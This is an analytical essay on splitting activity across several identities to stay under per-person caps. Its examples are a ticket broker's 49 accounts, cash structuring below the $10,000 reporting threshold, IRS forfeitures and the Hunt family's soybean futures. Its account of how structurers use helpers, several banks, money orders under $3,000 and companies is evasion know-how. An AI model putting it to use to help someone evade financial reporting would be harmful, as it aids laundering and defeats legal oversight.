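# Splitting activity across identities to stay under limits set per person, account or agent

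## How splitting defeats a limit set per person or account

Many rules limit how much each person or account may do, with a separate count for each. For example, a ticket seller may allow six tickets per customer, and an online service may limit how many requests an account can make each minute. Someone who uses several accounts can keep each one under the limit while their total goes far over it.

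In 2023, each customer could buy at most six tickets to a show on Taylor Swift's Eras Tour. In August 2025 the FTC, the US agency for consumer protection and competition, sued the ticket broker Key Investment Group, alleging that the company and its affiliates had used 49 accounts to buy 273 tickets to one of these shows. At six tickets each, 46 accounts would have been enough, so no account had to exceed the limit. According to the complaint, the broker bought at least 379,776 tickets from Ticketmaster across all events in just over a year.

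The six-ticket rule is a per-entity cap, which limits how much each person, account or agent may do and keeps a separate count for each. An identity is whatever counts as one entity under the rule, such as a name, an account, a cryptographic key or the registration of a software agent. The controller is the person or organisation that decides what one or more identities do. Splitting means dividing one controller's activity into parts that each stay under a cap, whether across identities, transactions or time. Computer scientists call it a Sybil attack when one party poses as many separate participants in a system that counts participants. Each running copy of an AI agent is called an agent instance, and its controller is called the operator, the person or organisation that runs the instances and answers for them. In *Identity Amortization*, Maleki, Sainz and colleagues (2026) also distinguish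 identities from the parties behind them. They add that the main difficulty is that a system may be unable to tell whether two identities share a controller.

Such caps exist for several reasons, the most familiar of which is to share capacity fairly. OpenAI's *Rate limits* explains that the company caps requests to its models partly because one heavy user could slow the service for everyone else, and also to prevent abuse and manage the total load on its machines. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing arm, likewise advises businesses that run AI agents to cap each customer's requests and tool calls so that no single customer uses up the shared capacity. Other limits give early warning. A reporting threshold is an amount above which someone must report an act, even though the act is lawful. Dividing cash transactions to stay below such a threshold is the offence of structuring. Caps also slow activity,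 which gives people time to catch mistakes. OpenAI tells developers to set a usage limit for each of their users and to consider manually reviewing anyone who exceeds it.

### The arithmetic

To do Q units of something under a cap of c units per identity, a controller needs n = Q/c identities, rounded up. Whether that is worth doing depends on four other quantities: the value v of one unit to the controller, the cost k of an identity, the chance p of being caught using it, and the loss F if caught. A further identity is worth using as long as

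v·c > k + p·F

The left side is what the controller earns from an identity by using it up to the cap, and the right side is what the identity costs, including the risk.

The reasoning comes from the economics of crime. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, assumed that a person commits an offence when its expected utility exceeds what the same time and resources would yield elsewhere. Stigler (1974) used the product p·F in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, where a $1,000 fine with a one-in-ten chance of conviction deters, as a first approximation, like a loss of $100. Margolin and Levine applied the idea to computer networks in *Quantifying resistance to the Sybil attack*. They define a critical value for each application and each aim of the attacker, and the attack is worthwhile only if the value of the aim divided by the cost of identities exceeds that critical value.

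An example with invented numbers illustrates the condition. A website allows each account 100 downloads a month, and a reseller wants 2,050, which would take 21 accounts. Each download is worth 5 cents to the reseller. An account costs $1, and the site catches one account in fifty, which costs the reseller $100. The expected cost of an account is therefore $3, made up of the $1 price and $2 for the risk of being caught. An account that uses its full allowance earns $5, so it is profitable. The twenty-first account would be used for only 50 downloads, worth $2.50, so the reseller stops at twenty accounts and 2,000 downloads. If accounts cost $4 each, the expected cost would be $6 and even a fully used account would lose money.

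Leaving punishment aside, a splitter pays the cost of an identity divided by the cap, k/c, for each unit. In the example, that is one cent a download. Halving the cap to 50 would double that price but also halve every honest user's allowance. As k approaches zero, so does the price, and only the risk of punishment limits anyone prepared to split. *Manipulating Scrip Systems* (2009), a study of online communities whose members pay one another in an internal currency, describes the limiting case, in which extra identities cost nothing and the dominant strategy is to create as many as possible.

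The cap restricts most the people who respect it, because an honest user with one identity cannot buy more at any price. Someone who needs 150 downloads for research stops at 100, while the reseller gets 2,000 by spending $20 and taking some risk.

In practice k is often small. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* gives average prices for the text-message verification that platforms require for new accounts. In the year to July 2025 these were $0.26 in the United States, $0.10 in Britain and $0.08 in Russia, compared with $3.24 in Australia and $4.93 in Japan. High prices in one country protect a platform only if accounts from elsewhere are less useful. A fake Facebook account registered in Russia can post about a US election, so for that purpose the price in the cheapest country determines k.

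### Where the condition is too simple

The condition treats v, k and p as fixed numbers, and in most real settings all of them move with n.

The value of a unit may fall as the splitter takes more. *The Cost of Sybils, Credible Commitments, and False-Name Proof Mechanisms* (2023) gives an example in which participants share a prize of 10 in proportion to the identities they hold. Others hold three identities, and each identity costs 0.1. A player nets 2.4 with one identity and 3.8 with two. Extending the formula to more identities shows that the net gain peaks at about 6.8 with fourteen and then declines, because each new identity takes less from the others' shares and more from the player's own.

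The cost of an identity may also fall. *Counteracting Inequality in Markets via Convex Pricing* (2020) acknowledges that after one fake identity, the next may be easier to make. One reason is that several identities can share a resource, as when one phone number verifies five accounts. Using phone-verification prices from 2013 and 2014, Maleki and colleagues found that estimating the cost of each account separately overstates the splitter's cost by a factor of between 1.6 and 4.3. The price per unit also falls when the cap renews but the charge for the identity does not. If the cap renews every month and an account lasts ten months, the price per unit is k/(10c).

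The largest simplification concerns p, the chance of catching each identity. Even if p stays the same, the chance of catching at least one identity grows as their number increases. Stigler gives this chance as 1 − (1 − p)^n for n offences, which is about one in three for the reseller's twenty accounts. This does the reseller little harm if the site closes one account and learns nothing about the other nineteen. But if the site can connect the accounts, so that one discovery exposes them all and the reseller loses $100 on each, the expected loss rises from $40 to about $665. The reseller earns only $80 after paying for the accounts, so a small expected profit becomes a large expected loss.

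Comparing identities can probably reveal that they share a controller. Ariyarathne and Menczer (2026), in *Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation*, found that accounts in the same coordinated campaign change their behaviour over time in highly similar ways. Silva, Pote and colleagues (2026), in *A null model to detect coordinated online behavior*, tested a method on nine datasets with over 152,000 accounts. Detection improved when they combined evidence across several indicators and across each account's possible partners.

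How much this helps depends on the size of the group. Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä (2026), in *Statistical Detectability of Coordination*, score each pair of accounts by how surprising the timing of their shared actions would be if the two were independent, and derive how strong that signal must be for anyone to detect a group. In a population of 10,000 accounts, their formula puts the minimum about four times lower for a group of 100 than for a group of 10. Below the minimum, no test can bring the combined chances of a false alarm and a miss under 0.34, however much computing power it uses. They also warn against reading too much into clusters, because search methods return significantly dense groups of accounts even when they fail to find the real operation.

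So p probably rises with n much more for a large, careless splitter than for a small one. *Identity and Personhood in Digital Democracy* (2020) describes a case that detectors handle poorly, in which many people each run a few extra identities and connect them mainly to honest users rather than to one another.

### Five responses

A rule-maker can counter splitting by making identities harder or more expensive to obtain, punishing splitting, counting all activity under one controller together, capping total activity across all identities, or lowering the value of each unit.

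Making identities costly raises k. Ticketmaster does this by checking accounts, credit cards, internet addresses and phone numbers, but the FTC's complaint describes a way around each check, including purchased accounts and equipment for receiving verification codes in bulk. *Manipulating Scrip Systems* argues that a modest cost can be enough where an extra identity brings little benefit. But honest users pay that cost too, and *Identity and Personhood in Digital Democracy* points out that any cost most people can afford is a minor business expense for a wealthy attacker. The effect also depends on which cost goes up. In one of the calculations by Maleki and colleagues, honest users buy single verification codes while a splitter puts five accounts on each SIM card. Adding a cent to the price of a code therefore raises costs only for the honest users. Allowing at most three accounts per phone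 number raises the splitter's bill for 60 accounts from $5.38 to $8.74, at no extra cost to a person with one account.

The expected penalty depends on p and F. Raising F takes no extra police work, but Stigler warned that penalties must keep rising with the offence. A thief who loses a hand for taking $5 may as well take $5,000, and a controller who faces the same penalty for two identities as for two hundred has no reason to stop at two. F is also often small. If the only sanction is closing the account, the splitter loses little more than the price of a replacement. In the reseller's case, F would drop from $100 to about $1, and the expected penalty from $2 to 2 cents.

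An aggregation rule makes n irrelevant by adding up the activity of all identities under one controller before applying the cap, so the reseller's twenty accounts count as 2,000 downloads against a limit of 100. OpenAI partly does this by counting its own limits per organisation and project rather than per user. *Risk-Based Auto-Deleveraging* (2026), on the rules by which a trading venue forces participants to close positions, offers a useful test for any such rule: dividing one account into several with the same combined holdings should not reduce what the participant has to give up. An aggregation rule passes if the enforcer knows who controls what, which is the hard part. The enforcer also has to decide what counts as a controller. Relix's *FTC Targets Secondary Ticketing Industry for BOTS Act Violations* quotes Key Investment Group's objection that the FTC applies ticket limits "on a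 company level and not individual", which the broker thinks would put most companies in breach of the law.

A shared-resource cap avoids the question of control by limiting the total activity a system accepts, whoever it comes from. *Big Bird* (2025), a design for rationing how much websites can learn from a user's device, combines such a cap with a quota for each site. An attacker can consume up to one quota per site, but never more than the overall budget. *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) applies a similar bound to payments between AI agents. If honest agents extend two lines of trust worth 10 each to a dishonest group, they can lose at most 20 to it, however many identities the group creates. But a shared cap doesn't divide the total fairly, so a splitter can use all of it and leave honest users with none, which is a good reason to keep a per-entity cap as well.

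The remaining response is to lower v. A ticket that admits only its original buyer is worth little to a broker. A charge on every unit also lowers v, and splitting does not reduce the charge. *Counteracting Inequality in Markets via Convex Pricing* finds an incentive to split when the price per unit rises with the quantity bought, but not when it is constant. At 3 cents a download, the reseller's gain on each download falls to 2 cents, so a full account earns $2, less than the $3 it costs. But an honest user then pays $3 for 100 downloads that used to be free.

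### Accidents

All of this concerns deliberate splitting, where a controller obtains further identities to get more than c. A per-entity cap still works against a single faulty process, even where identities are free. A program stuck in a loop may send the same request thousands of times, but such a fault does not normally open new accounts, so n stays at one and the cap stops the program at c.

A limit works only if something enforces it. On August 1, 2012, a faulty order router at the US brokerage Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders into the stock market in 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million. The SEC, the US securities regulator, found that Knight's risk controls could not stop orders that exceeded the firm's own capital thresholds. Knight had an account with a position limit. According to the law firm WilmerHale's summary, *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5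 Violations with SEC*, the account was not linked to an automated control that could block further orders, and the trading exceeded the limit.

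## Cash deposits kept below the $10,000 reporting threshold

A bank in the United States must file a currency transaction report when a customer deposits or withdraws more than $10,000 in cash in one business day. The report goes to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the Treasury, and includes the customer's name, address, Social Security number and occupation. Casinos file the same report, and so do money services businesses, which cash cheques, transfer money and exchange currency. The bank still accepts cash above the threshold, so splitting a large sum only avoids the report, which may be very useful to a drug dealer but of no use to a grocer.

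### How a bank adds up a day's cash

In 1987 the Treasury added an aggregation rule because customers were dividing their cash to avoid reports. *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024), from the Government Accountability Office, describes the rule. A bank must treat several cash transactions as one if it knows they are by or on behalf of the same person and they add up to more than $10,000 in a business day. It counts deposits and withdrawals separately and includes all its branches and cash machines. If a shopkeeper deposits $4,000 at each of three branches on Monday, the bank counts the deposits as $12,000 and files a report. It also files one if three employees each deposit $4,000 into the shop's account that day, because they are acting for the same customer.

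Under the rule, a bank adds up only the cash deposited with it on the same day. Someone with $45,000 can deposit $9,000 a day for five days, or $9,000 at each of five banks on one day, and no bank will receive more than $9,000 in a day. Five helpers can also take $9,000 each to a single bank, provided they don't all deposit it in the controller's account. They might use their own accounts, or buy money orders and hand them over. A bank must keep a record of anyone who buys money orders with $3,000 or more in cash, so a careful splitter stays below that figure too and needs 16 purchases instead of five.

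To notice the helpers, a bank has to ask who they are. Some of the banks that GAO interviewed identify the person at the counter for every cash transaction, and one large bank does so from $500. Three other large banks collect no information about that person below $10,000. If someone makes several small deposits into other people's accounts at one of those three, the bank probably won't count them toward that person's total. Representatives of two banks wanted to total cash transactions only by the customer who benefits, not by the person at the counter. That would be simpler for the banks, but it would also make it easier to use helpers. Futures market regulators, who add up a trader's positions across accounts, have also had to decide when one person is acting for another.

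### The offence of structuring

Congress passed the Bank Secrecy Act in 1970, and the Treasury set the $10,000 threshold under it in 1972. For years it was unclear whether dividing cash to stay below the threshold was illegal. Several federal appeals courts did not consider it a crime, according to *2033. Structuring*, a page from the Justice Department's archived manual for prosecutors. Congress made it a crime in October 1986, in section 5324 of title 31 of the US Code. The section forbids causing a bank to omit a report or file a false one, or structuring a transaction with one or more banks, if the purpose is to evade the reporting requirement. It also forbids attempting or helping to do any of this.

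The original law punished only those who broke it "willfully", and defendants began to argue that they had not known structuring was illegal. Nearly every court rejected the argument until 1993, when one federal appeals court accepted it. In January 1994, a divided Supreme Court held in *Ratzlaf v. United States* that the government had to prove the defendant knew structuring was illegal. It was no longer enough to prove that the defendant knew about the bank's reports and had divided the cash to avoid one.

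There is a reasonable case for that reading, because dividing one's own money into smaller deposits is not obviously wrong, and a person could do it deliberately without suspecting that it was a felony. But knowledge of the law is hard to prove, and investigators had generally not collected evidence of it. Prosecutors had to drop many pending cases, and people already convicted petitioned the courts because the ruling applied retroactively. Congress responded within the year by removing the word "willfully" for offences completed after September 23, 1994, so prosecutors of those offences need to prove only that the defendant knew of the reporting duty and acted to evade it.

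The maximum sentence for structuring is five years in prison. According to the statute's text in OpenJurist's *31 USC 5324*, the maximum rises to ten years if the offender was also breaking another US law or if the structuring was part of a pattern of illegal activity involving more than $100,000 in twelve months.

Making cash deposits below the threshold is a crime only if the depositor is trying to evade the report. The regulations define structuring as conducting cash transactions "in any amount", at one or more institutions, on one or more days and in any manner, for the purpose of evading the report. FFIEC's *Appendix G*, part of the manual that US bank examiners use, adds that the transactions need not exceed $10,000 at any one bank on any single day. A person who takes $9,000 to each of five banks to avoid a report has committed the offence, even though none of the banks had to report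 the cash. A restaurant that deposits its daily takings of $9,000 every evening has done nothing wrong. The offence covers splitting across days and banks, which the aggregation rule misses, but only where someone can show that the depositor meant to evade the report.

### How banks detect it

A bank can't directly observe whether a customer intends to avoid a report, so its staff and software look for patterns that suggest it. A customer may make repeated deposits just under $10,000, or take back some of the cash after learning that the deposit must be reported. Money orders bought elsewhere can also show signs of it, and the examiners' manual mentions sequential serial numbers, matching handwriting, and the same small stamp or initials on each one.

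The manual also warns banks not to assume structuring just because a customer deposits $9,900 on Monday and another $9,900 on Wednesday. The bank should review the account's history and what it knows about the customer before deciding whether the deposits are suspicious. A shop with steady takings and a person with no known source of cash could both make these two deposits.

If the bank does suspect structuring, it must file a different form, a suspicious activity report. *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements* (October 2025), issued by FinCEN and four other regulators, clarified when this duty applies. The bank must report if the transactions involve at least $5,000 and it knows, suspects or has reason to suspect that the customer designed them to evade a reporting requirement. Transactions near $10,000 do not by themselves require a report, and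 the bank does not have to document a decision not to file one. The guidance did not change the law, but it probably makes banks less inclined to report every customer who comes close to the threshold just to be safe.

Deposits split across several banks are harder for any one bank to detect. US law lets registered institutions share information about suspected money laundering, and more than 7,200 had registered by fiscal 2025. But FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* counts only about 65,000 suspicious activity reports that referred to such sharing, or 1.4% of the total. Investigators therefore have to make most of the connections afterwards, by searching many banks' reports in FinCEN's database.

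A splitter who avoids a currency report may well trigger a suspicious activity report instead, which is worse for the splitter. Currency reports are routine and mostly describe lawful business, but a bank files a suspicious activity report to tell investigators that it thinks something is wrong. Many of the law enforcement officials GAO interviewed valued the threshold because criminals know about it and become easier to catch when they try to stay below it. In the cost condition, the threshold increases p, the chance of detection, for anyone who tries to avoid it.

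### Twenty-one million reports a year

Financial institutions filed 21.5 million currency transaction reports in fiscal 2025, up from 20.6 million in 2022. Over the same period, suspicious activity reports rose from 4.3 million to 4.8 million. GAO found that institutions listed more than 900,000 structuring activities on these reports in each fiscal year from 2019 to 2023. That is about one for every five reports filed in 2022 and 2023, but the share of reports that mention structuring may be somewhat lower because a single report can list several activities.

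Currency reports are numerous partly because the threshold has stayed at $10,000 since 1972. Adjusted for inflation, it would have been about $72,880 in 2023. The fixed threshold covers far more ordinary business than it did at first, and it also makes splitting more laborious. In 1972 a person could deposit $10,000 at once without a report, but in 2023 they had to split the equivalent sum into eight deposits to avoid one. GAO calculated that a threshold adjusted for inflation would have reduced the number of currency reports by at least 90% in every year since 2014.

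Investigators open few of these reports. Institutions filed about 167 million between fiscal 2014 and 2023, and by the end of that period law enforcement agencies had accessed 5.4% of them through FinCEN's search portal. Some agencies also download the data into their own systems. GAO included those systems in a count for 2023 alone and found that agencies had accessed less than 3% of the ten years' reports that year. These figures can overstate or understate use, because an investigator can download thousands of reports without reading them, or read the main details in a list of search results without opening any.

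Investigators use the reports mainly as a database to search for names, so a low figure doesn't count against them as much as it might seem. Police aren't expected to look up most of the cars in a vehicle register either. In GAO's survey, an estimated 96% of agencies had used currency reports in the previous three years, and 91% considered them important to investigations or prosecutions. But an estimated 90% could have used suspicious activity reports instead, and 64% could have done so with similar efficiency. The currency reports seem useful but not indispensable, which makes the cost of collecting so many of them harder to justify.

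The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, makes the strongest case that the data is useful. The IRS (2026) reports that its criminal investigators searched Bank Secrecy Act records in 94% of their cases in fiscal 2025. In two-thirds of the investigations they opened, the main subject had at least one currency report on file. Of those investigations, 89% included a report the bank produced by adding up several transactions in a day. This suggests that the aggregation rule often captures cash that would otherwise have gone unreported, although some of the combined reports may include a single transaction above $10,000, which would have been reported anyway.

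These figures show that suspects often have reports on file, but not that the reports helped to catch them. A business owner who handles a lot of cash will have currency reports whether or not they cheat on taxes. A better measure is how many cases begin with a report, and that number is much smaller. According to FinCEN's review, 11.7% of the tax agency's investigations started from a Bank Secrecy Act filing. Suspicious activity reports prompted nine out of ten of those and currency reports fewer than one in ten, so only about one investigation in a hundred began with a currency report.

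### Seizures of lawful money

Some of the people who keep their deposits below $10,000 have nothing to hide. In the early 2010s the IRS often took their money anyway through civil forfeiture, which lets the government take property without convicting its owner of a crime. A judge could approve a seizure on probable cause, and the pattern of deposits was usually the main evidence.

*Criminal Investigation Enforced Structuring Laws Primarily Against Legal Source Funds* (2017), a report by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration, which audits the IRS, examined a random sample of these seizures from fiscal 2012 to 2014. The auditors could trace the money's source in 278 investigations. In 252 of them, or 91%, they found no illegal source and no illegal activity connected with the structuring. Investigators had established tax violations in 21 of the 252. In the other 231 cases,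 the government kept $17.1 million, about $74,000 per case on average. Most of the owners ran businesses that handle cash, such as shops, restaurants and petrol stations.

The 91% applies only to seizures for which structuring was the main legal ground, not to structuring in general. When agents had evidence of drug dealing, they could often rely on other laws. Not all the owners were innocent of structuring, either. In 141 of the 229 interviews whose records TIGTA reviewed, the owner knew that large cash transactions required some kind of form and admitted to deliberately staying below $10,000. In 39 interviews, owners said they wanted to keep their transactions from the government.

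Others gave explanations unrelated to evasion. Some owners said that an insurance policy restricted them to transactions below $10,000, and others were depositing business takings or withdrawing money to buy stock. TIGTA counted 54 interviews with explanations like these, and agents had considered or checked the explanation in only 11. Another 30 owners mentioned reasons such as personal safety, bank fees, advice from a friend or a bank employee, or the trouble of filling out forms. An owner who stays under the threshold only to avoid the forms has still acted to avoid a report, and since 1994 not knowing that this is a crime has been no defence.

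In 210 of the 229 cases, agents interviewed the owner after the seizure, which made mistakes more likely because the judge who approved the warrant had not heard the owner's side. Only one of the 252 owners with lawful money pursued the case until a judge decided it, and she won because the government had missed a filing deadline. In 87 of 235 files, the splitting had not concealed anything, because the bank had added up deposits from the same day and filed currency reports, usually without the depositor's knowledge.

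This kind of enforcement probably falls hardest on people who make little effort to hide. A shopkeeper who repeatedly deposits $9,500 into the shop's own account creates an obvious pattern under one name. A professional launderer who pays several people to use several banks is harder to connect to the money. The shopkeeper is therefore more likely to be caught, despite having much less to gain from avoiding a report.

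The IRS replied, correctly, that the law does not require structured money to have an illegal source. It had nevertheless changed its policy in October 2014 and stopped seizing lawfully earned money for structuring alone, unless the circumstances were exceptional. Investigations with civil seizures for structuring fell from 171 in fiscal 2014 to 22 in fiscal 2015. From June 2016 the agency sent about 1,860 letters inviting owners to ask for their money back, and it had received 454 petitions when TIGTA published its findings. TIGTA thought that owners in the 231 cases should not have to ask. Congress later put a similar restriction into law with the Taxpayer First Act of 2019, which allows the IRS to seize property for structuring only if the money came from an illegal source or the owner structured it to conceal another crime.

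### Lowering the threshold near the border

Since 1988 the Treasury has been able to lower the threshold temporarily in a particular area. Congress granted this power because launderers were keeping their transactions below $10,000. In March 2025 FinCEN used this power against Mexican drug cartels, ordering money services businesses in 30 ZIP codes in California and Texas, home to more than a million people, to report cash transactions above $200.

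One of the businesses was Novedades y Servicios, a small shop in San Diego that cashes pay cheques and sends money transfers. It had never handled a transaction above $10,000, and the order covered at least 99% of its business. According to *Novedades y Servicios, Inc. v. FinCEN* (2026), the decision of the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, in the shop's lawsuit, the owner expected 14 to 17 hours of extra paperwork a day. In the one week before a judge blocked the order there, the shop lost 50% to 60% of the customers she explained the new rule to. Some told her they would go to businesses in other ZIP codes, and a similar shop outside the area was a five-minute drive away.

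FinCEN raised the figure to $1,000 in September 2025 and later added areas in Arizona and New Mexico. In July 2026 the appeals court upheld the California injunction by two votes to one. It held that the original order was probably a general rule, which FinCEN could not issue without first inviting public comment, and that the agency had failed to consider the cost of compliance. In September FinCEN issued a new order, *Geographic Targeting Order Imposing Recordkeeping and Reporting Requirements* (2026), which covers cash transactions from $1,000 to $10,000 in parts of Texas and New Mexico until March 1, 2027. The order no longer includes California and Arizona, as noted in *FinCEN Renews Financial Surveillance Order Declared Illegal in 9th Circuit* (2026) by the Institute for Justice, which represents the San Diego shop. A separate injunction exempts some Texas businesses, and the government's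 appeal against it was still pending on September 1, according to The Identity Project's *9th Circuit upholds injunction against cash transaction reporting order* (2026).

A lower threshold makes splitting more work inside the area. Someone who wants to send $9,000 without a report needs one transaction under the normal rule, ten under the $1,000 order and 45 under the $200 order. Section 5324 also makes it a crime to evade the local threshold. But the splitter can avoid the order by driving to a ZIP code outside the area. In 1989 the Treasury planned to keep such orders confidential because criminals who learned of one would "move on to another non-targeted branch", but it published the border orders.

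Patterns are probably also harder to recognise at the $1,000 threshold. A series of $9,900 cash deposits stands out at most banks, but a $950 money transfer could easily be rent or a month's support for a parent, and a shop that handles hundreds of such transfers has little reason to suspect any of them. The order encourages businesses to report attempts to evade the $1,000 threshold, but they are not required to file a suspicious activity report on amounts below $2,000.

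### Raising it to $30,000

Meanwhile, members of Congress want to raise the national threshold. Senator John Kennedy of Louisiana introduced the STREAMLINE Act in October 2025. It would raise the threshold for currency reports from $10,000 to $30,000 within 180 days of becoming law, according to BillTrack50's *US S3017*, which still listed the bill as in committee in June 2026. The Washington Times (2025) reported that the bill would also raise the two main thresholds for suspicious activity reports, from $2,000 to $3,000 and from $5,000 to $10,000, and adjust all of these amounts for inflation every five years. The Treasury could raise the currency report threshold without the bill, since it set the $10,000 figure by regulation. In July, *US FinCEN chief pressed by lawmakers of both parties* (Roland, 2026) reported that FinCEN's director had told Congress that senior officials might take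 steps to raise the thresholds.

The main argument for the bill is that it would reduce the burden on banks and their customers. It would also protect some of the people whom TIGTA described, because a business that deposits $12,000 a week would no longer trigger a report and so would have no reason to make deposits that look like attempts to avoid one. A threshold of $30,000 would still be less than half of the 1972 threshold adjusted for inflation.

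Raising the threshold to $30,000 would make splitting easier for anyone with more than that to hide. A launderer with $90,000, who now needs at least nine deposits to avoid a currency report, would need only three, with fewer helpers and banks and fewer chances for a teller to become suspicious. Below $30,000 there would be no need to split at all. Investigators would lose the currency reports on these smaller sums, as well as the suspicious activity reports that attempts to avoid them now produce. GAO found that most agencies could work from suspicious activity reports instead of currency reports, but many of those reports exist only because people try to stay below $10,000.

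According to the IRS, the main subject had a currency report for less than $20,000 in nearly half of the investigations its criminal division opened in fiscal 2025. The median amounts on the reports used in investigations were between $12,000 and about $12,500. Most of these reports would not be filed if the threshold were $30,000. Some of the same people will also have had larger transactions on file, so fewer investigations would be affected than the number of missing reports suggests.

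### Companies as extra identities

A controller can also use companies instead of helpers. If three companies each deposit $9,000 at the same bank on the same day, the bank adds the deposits together only if it knows all three are acting for one person. The Anti-Money Laundering Act of 2020 required the Treasury to review how banks should aggregate the cash of businesses with a common owner. The review was due in January 2022, but GAO found in 2024 that FinCEN had not completed it.

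The same legislation included the Corporate Transparency Act, which set up a national register of the people who own or control companies. From January 2024 the act required most small companies to report their owners to FinCEN. Investigators could search the register, and banks could consult it with a customer's consent. In March 2025 FinCEN exempted every company formed in the United States, so only foreign companies registered to do business there still had to report.

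The register would mainly have helped connect companies that use different banks, since each bank knows only its own customers. Without it, an investigator who suspects that one person owns five companies with accounts at five banks has to obtain the ownership records from each bank separately. The register would have made little difference to how a single bank totals a day's cash deposits, because banks have their own rules for identifying the owners of companies that open accounts and could already add up deposits they knew belonged together.

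## The Hunt family's soybean futures

The regulator of US futures markets receives reports on large traders from the whole market, so it can add up what one trader holds under several names much more easily than a bank can. In April 1977 it sued members of the Hunt family, a Texas oil family, who together held far more soybean futures than the rules allowed one trader.

### Futures and position limits

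In a futures market, people buy and sell standardised contracts for the later delivery of a commodity, at a price they agree now. One soybean contract covers 5,000 bushels. The buyer has a long position and gains if the price rises, while the seller has a short position and gains if it falls. Most traders never handle soybeans, because they close their position before delivery by making the opposite trade.

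A speculative position limit caps how much any one trader may hold in futures. It exempts businesses that use futures to protect themselves against price changes, so it mainly restricts people betting on the price. The first federal limits, on grain futures, date from December 1938, according to a history published by the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which now regulates these markets.

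Congress authorised the limits because it believed that excessive speculation could cause sudden and unreasonable price changes. The extreme case is a corner, in which one trader has contracts to buy more soybeans than the sellers can find. The sellers must then pay almost any price to get out of their contracts. Manipulating prices is itself a crime, but a prosecution usually comes too late to protect people who have already traded at the manipulated price. In June 1979 Judge Decker, in *Memorandum Opinion and Order*, described position limits as partly a way to prevent manipulation.

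The limit for soybeans was one million bushels in 1951, two million from 1953 and three million (600 contracts) from 1971. It applied to a trader's net position, which is purchases minus sales. The limit covered the net position in each delivery month and in all months combined.

### Eight names

Nelson Bunker Hunt and William Herbert Hunt, sons of the oil billionaire H. L. Hunt, began trading soybeans in mid-1976. By August 1 each brother consistently held three million bushels, the most one person could hold. According to the decision of the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, in *Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Nelson Bunker Hunt et al* (Swygert, 1979), each had moved into contracts for March delivery by January 1977, through purchases almost identical in date and size. Over the next six weeks each made eight more trades, on the same days, through the same broker and at nearly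 the same prices.

The brothers could not buy more in their own names without exceeding the limit. On February 25 Nelson Bunker Hunt ordered 750,000 bushels of May soybeans in the name of his son Houston. Six days later he ordered another 750,000, divided equally among accounts he had opened for his three daughters. The children didn't have enough money in the bank to pay, so he covered the purchases with short-term, interest-free transfers from his own account.

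On March 1, William Herbert Hunt and his wife transferred their interests in a family company, Hunt Holdings, to their three sons. Less than a week later, one of the sons, Douglas, began buying July soybean futures for himself and for the company, partly with money from his father.

By April 14 the seven relatives and the company held more than 10.8 million bushels for May delivery, 7.7 million for July and 5.2 million for August, a total of about 23.7 million. Eight unconnected traders could have held that much without any of them exceeding the three-million-bushel limit. The brothers had also sold contracts for the next harvest, which reduced the family's net position across all months but not its May position, which alone was more than three times the limit.

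The family's position of 23.7 million bushels was roughly 2% of the 1976 US soybean crop, which was about 1.25 billion bushels. Chief Judge Markey, who dissented from part of the Seventh Circuit's decision, put the family's net long position at less than 2% of all soybean futures contracts. But the 23.7 million bushels were about 23% of the soybeans left over at the end of the season, which American Soybean Association's *U.S. Soybean Ending Stocks 1976-2001* (2002) puts at 103 million bushels. ABA Journal's *A tale of two silver markets* repeats an estimate that the family controlled a third of the US soybean crop. That can't be right if it refers to the harvest, but the estimate may have started as a comparison with leftover stocks.

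The smaller stock probably mattered more to anyone worried about a corner, because crushed soybeans cannot be delivered. Time reported that the CFTC had accused the family of trying "in effect" to corner a dwindling supply. But the CFTC sued only over the position limit, and according to Markey, it conceded in court that the Hunts' trading had not affected the market.

### When separate people count as one trader

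The CFTC told the family on April 14 that the agency could add their positions together, and filed suit two weeks later. It relied on an aggregation rule that Congress had written into the law on position limits. The rule counted two people's positions together if one directly or indirectly controlled the other's trading, or if they were acting under "an expressed or implied agreement or understanding".

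There was no written agreement, so the courts had to infer an agreement from how the family traded. The evidence included the brothers' matching trades and money that moved between relatives, such as advances from William Herbert to Nelson Bunker. An employee of the family's energy company also prepared statements that combined the brothers' holdings, and later added the trades of Nelson Bunker's children. The children had not opened their accounts, placed the first orders or arranged the financing.

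The Hunts presented evidence that family members had traded differently and that nobody directed all the trading. Markey found this fairly persuasive. Some of the children sold while their fathers were buying, some never came near three million bushels, and the combined statements only recorded trades that had already happened. He compared the case with an earlier prosecution in which a father had forged his sons' names, kept all the money in his own account and held daily family meetings to give instructions. Markey called the evidence of an understanding among the Hunts "feeble", but he voted to uphold the violation because an appeals court should not replace a trial judge's reasonable inference with its own.

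The family also argued that they had not intended to exceed the limit or influence prices. Swygert held that neither intention was necessary, since people acting together broke the law as soon as their combined position exceeded the limit. This makes the rule much easier to enforce than the ban on structuring, which requires proof of intent. Markey agreed that the CFTC didn't have to prove an attempt to manipulate prices, but warned against dropping intent altogether. Two people cannot have an understanding without knowing it, and a regulator that could ignore this might combine the positions of any two traders who happened to buy on the same day.

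The Hunts' broadest defence was that the limit was arbitrary. They argued that large traders' positions had no direct relationship to price changes, citing two studies, an economist's testimony and a CFTC commissioner's doubts. The court asked whether regulators had acted reasonably in 1971 on the evidence they had then, and most of the Hunts' evidence was newer. The 1971 record did include a report that played down the dangers of large positions, but it was written to justify raising the limit from two million bushels to three. The court could therefore uphold the limit without deciding whether the Hunts were right about the economics, whether three million was the right number, or whether a limit was needed at all.

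### A small penalty after four years

In September 1977 the trial judge found a violation but refused to order anything further. In February 1979 the Seventh Circuit upheld the violation and held that the judge should also have issued an injunction against future violations. The majority thought the Hunts were likely to break the limit again because their conduct had been systematic, they insisted they had done nothing wrong, and they were prominent commodity traders. Markey dissented, arguing that the CFTC had not shown any likelihood of another violation and that the family had since reduced its combined holdings to within the limit.

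Later events supported the majority's view. When silver prices surged in 1979 and 1980, commodity exchanges limited trading to cool the market. The CFTC alleged that the Hunts then tried to open new accounts in the names of other people and companies (Los Angeles Times, 1989). Nelson Bunker Hunt eventually accepted a ban on trading commodities in the United States.

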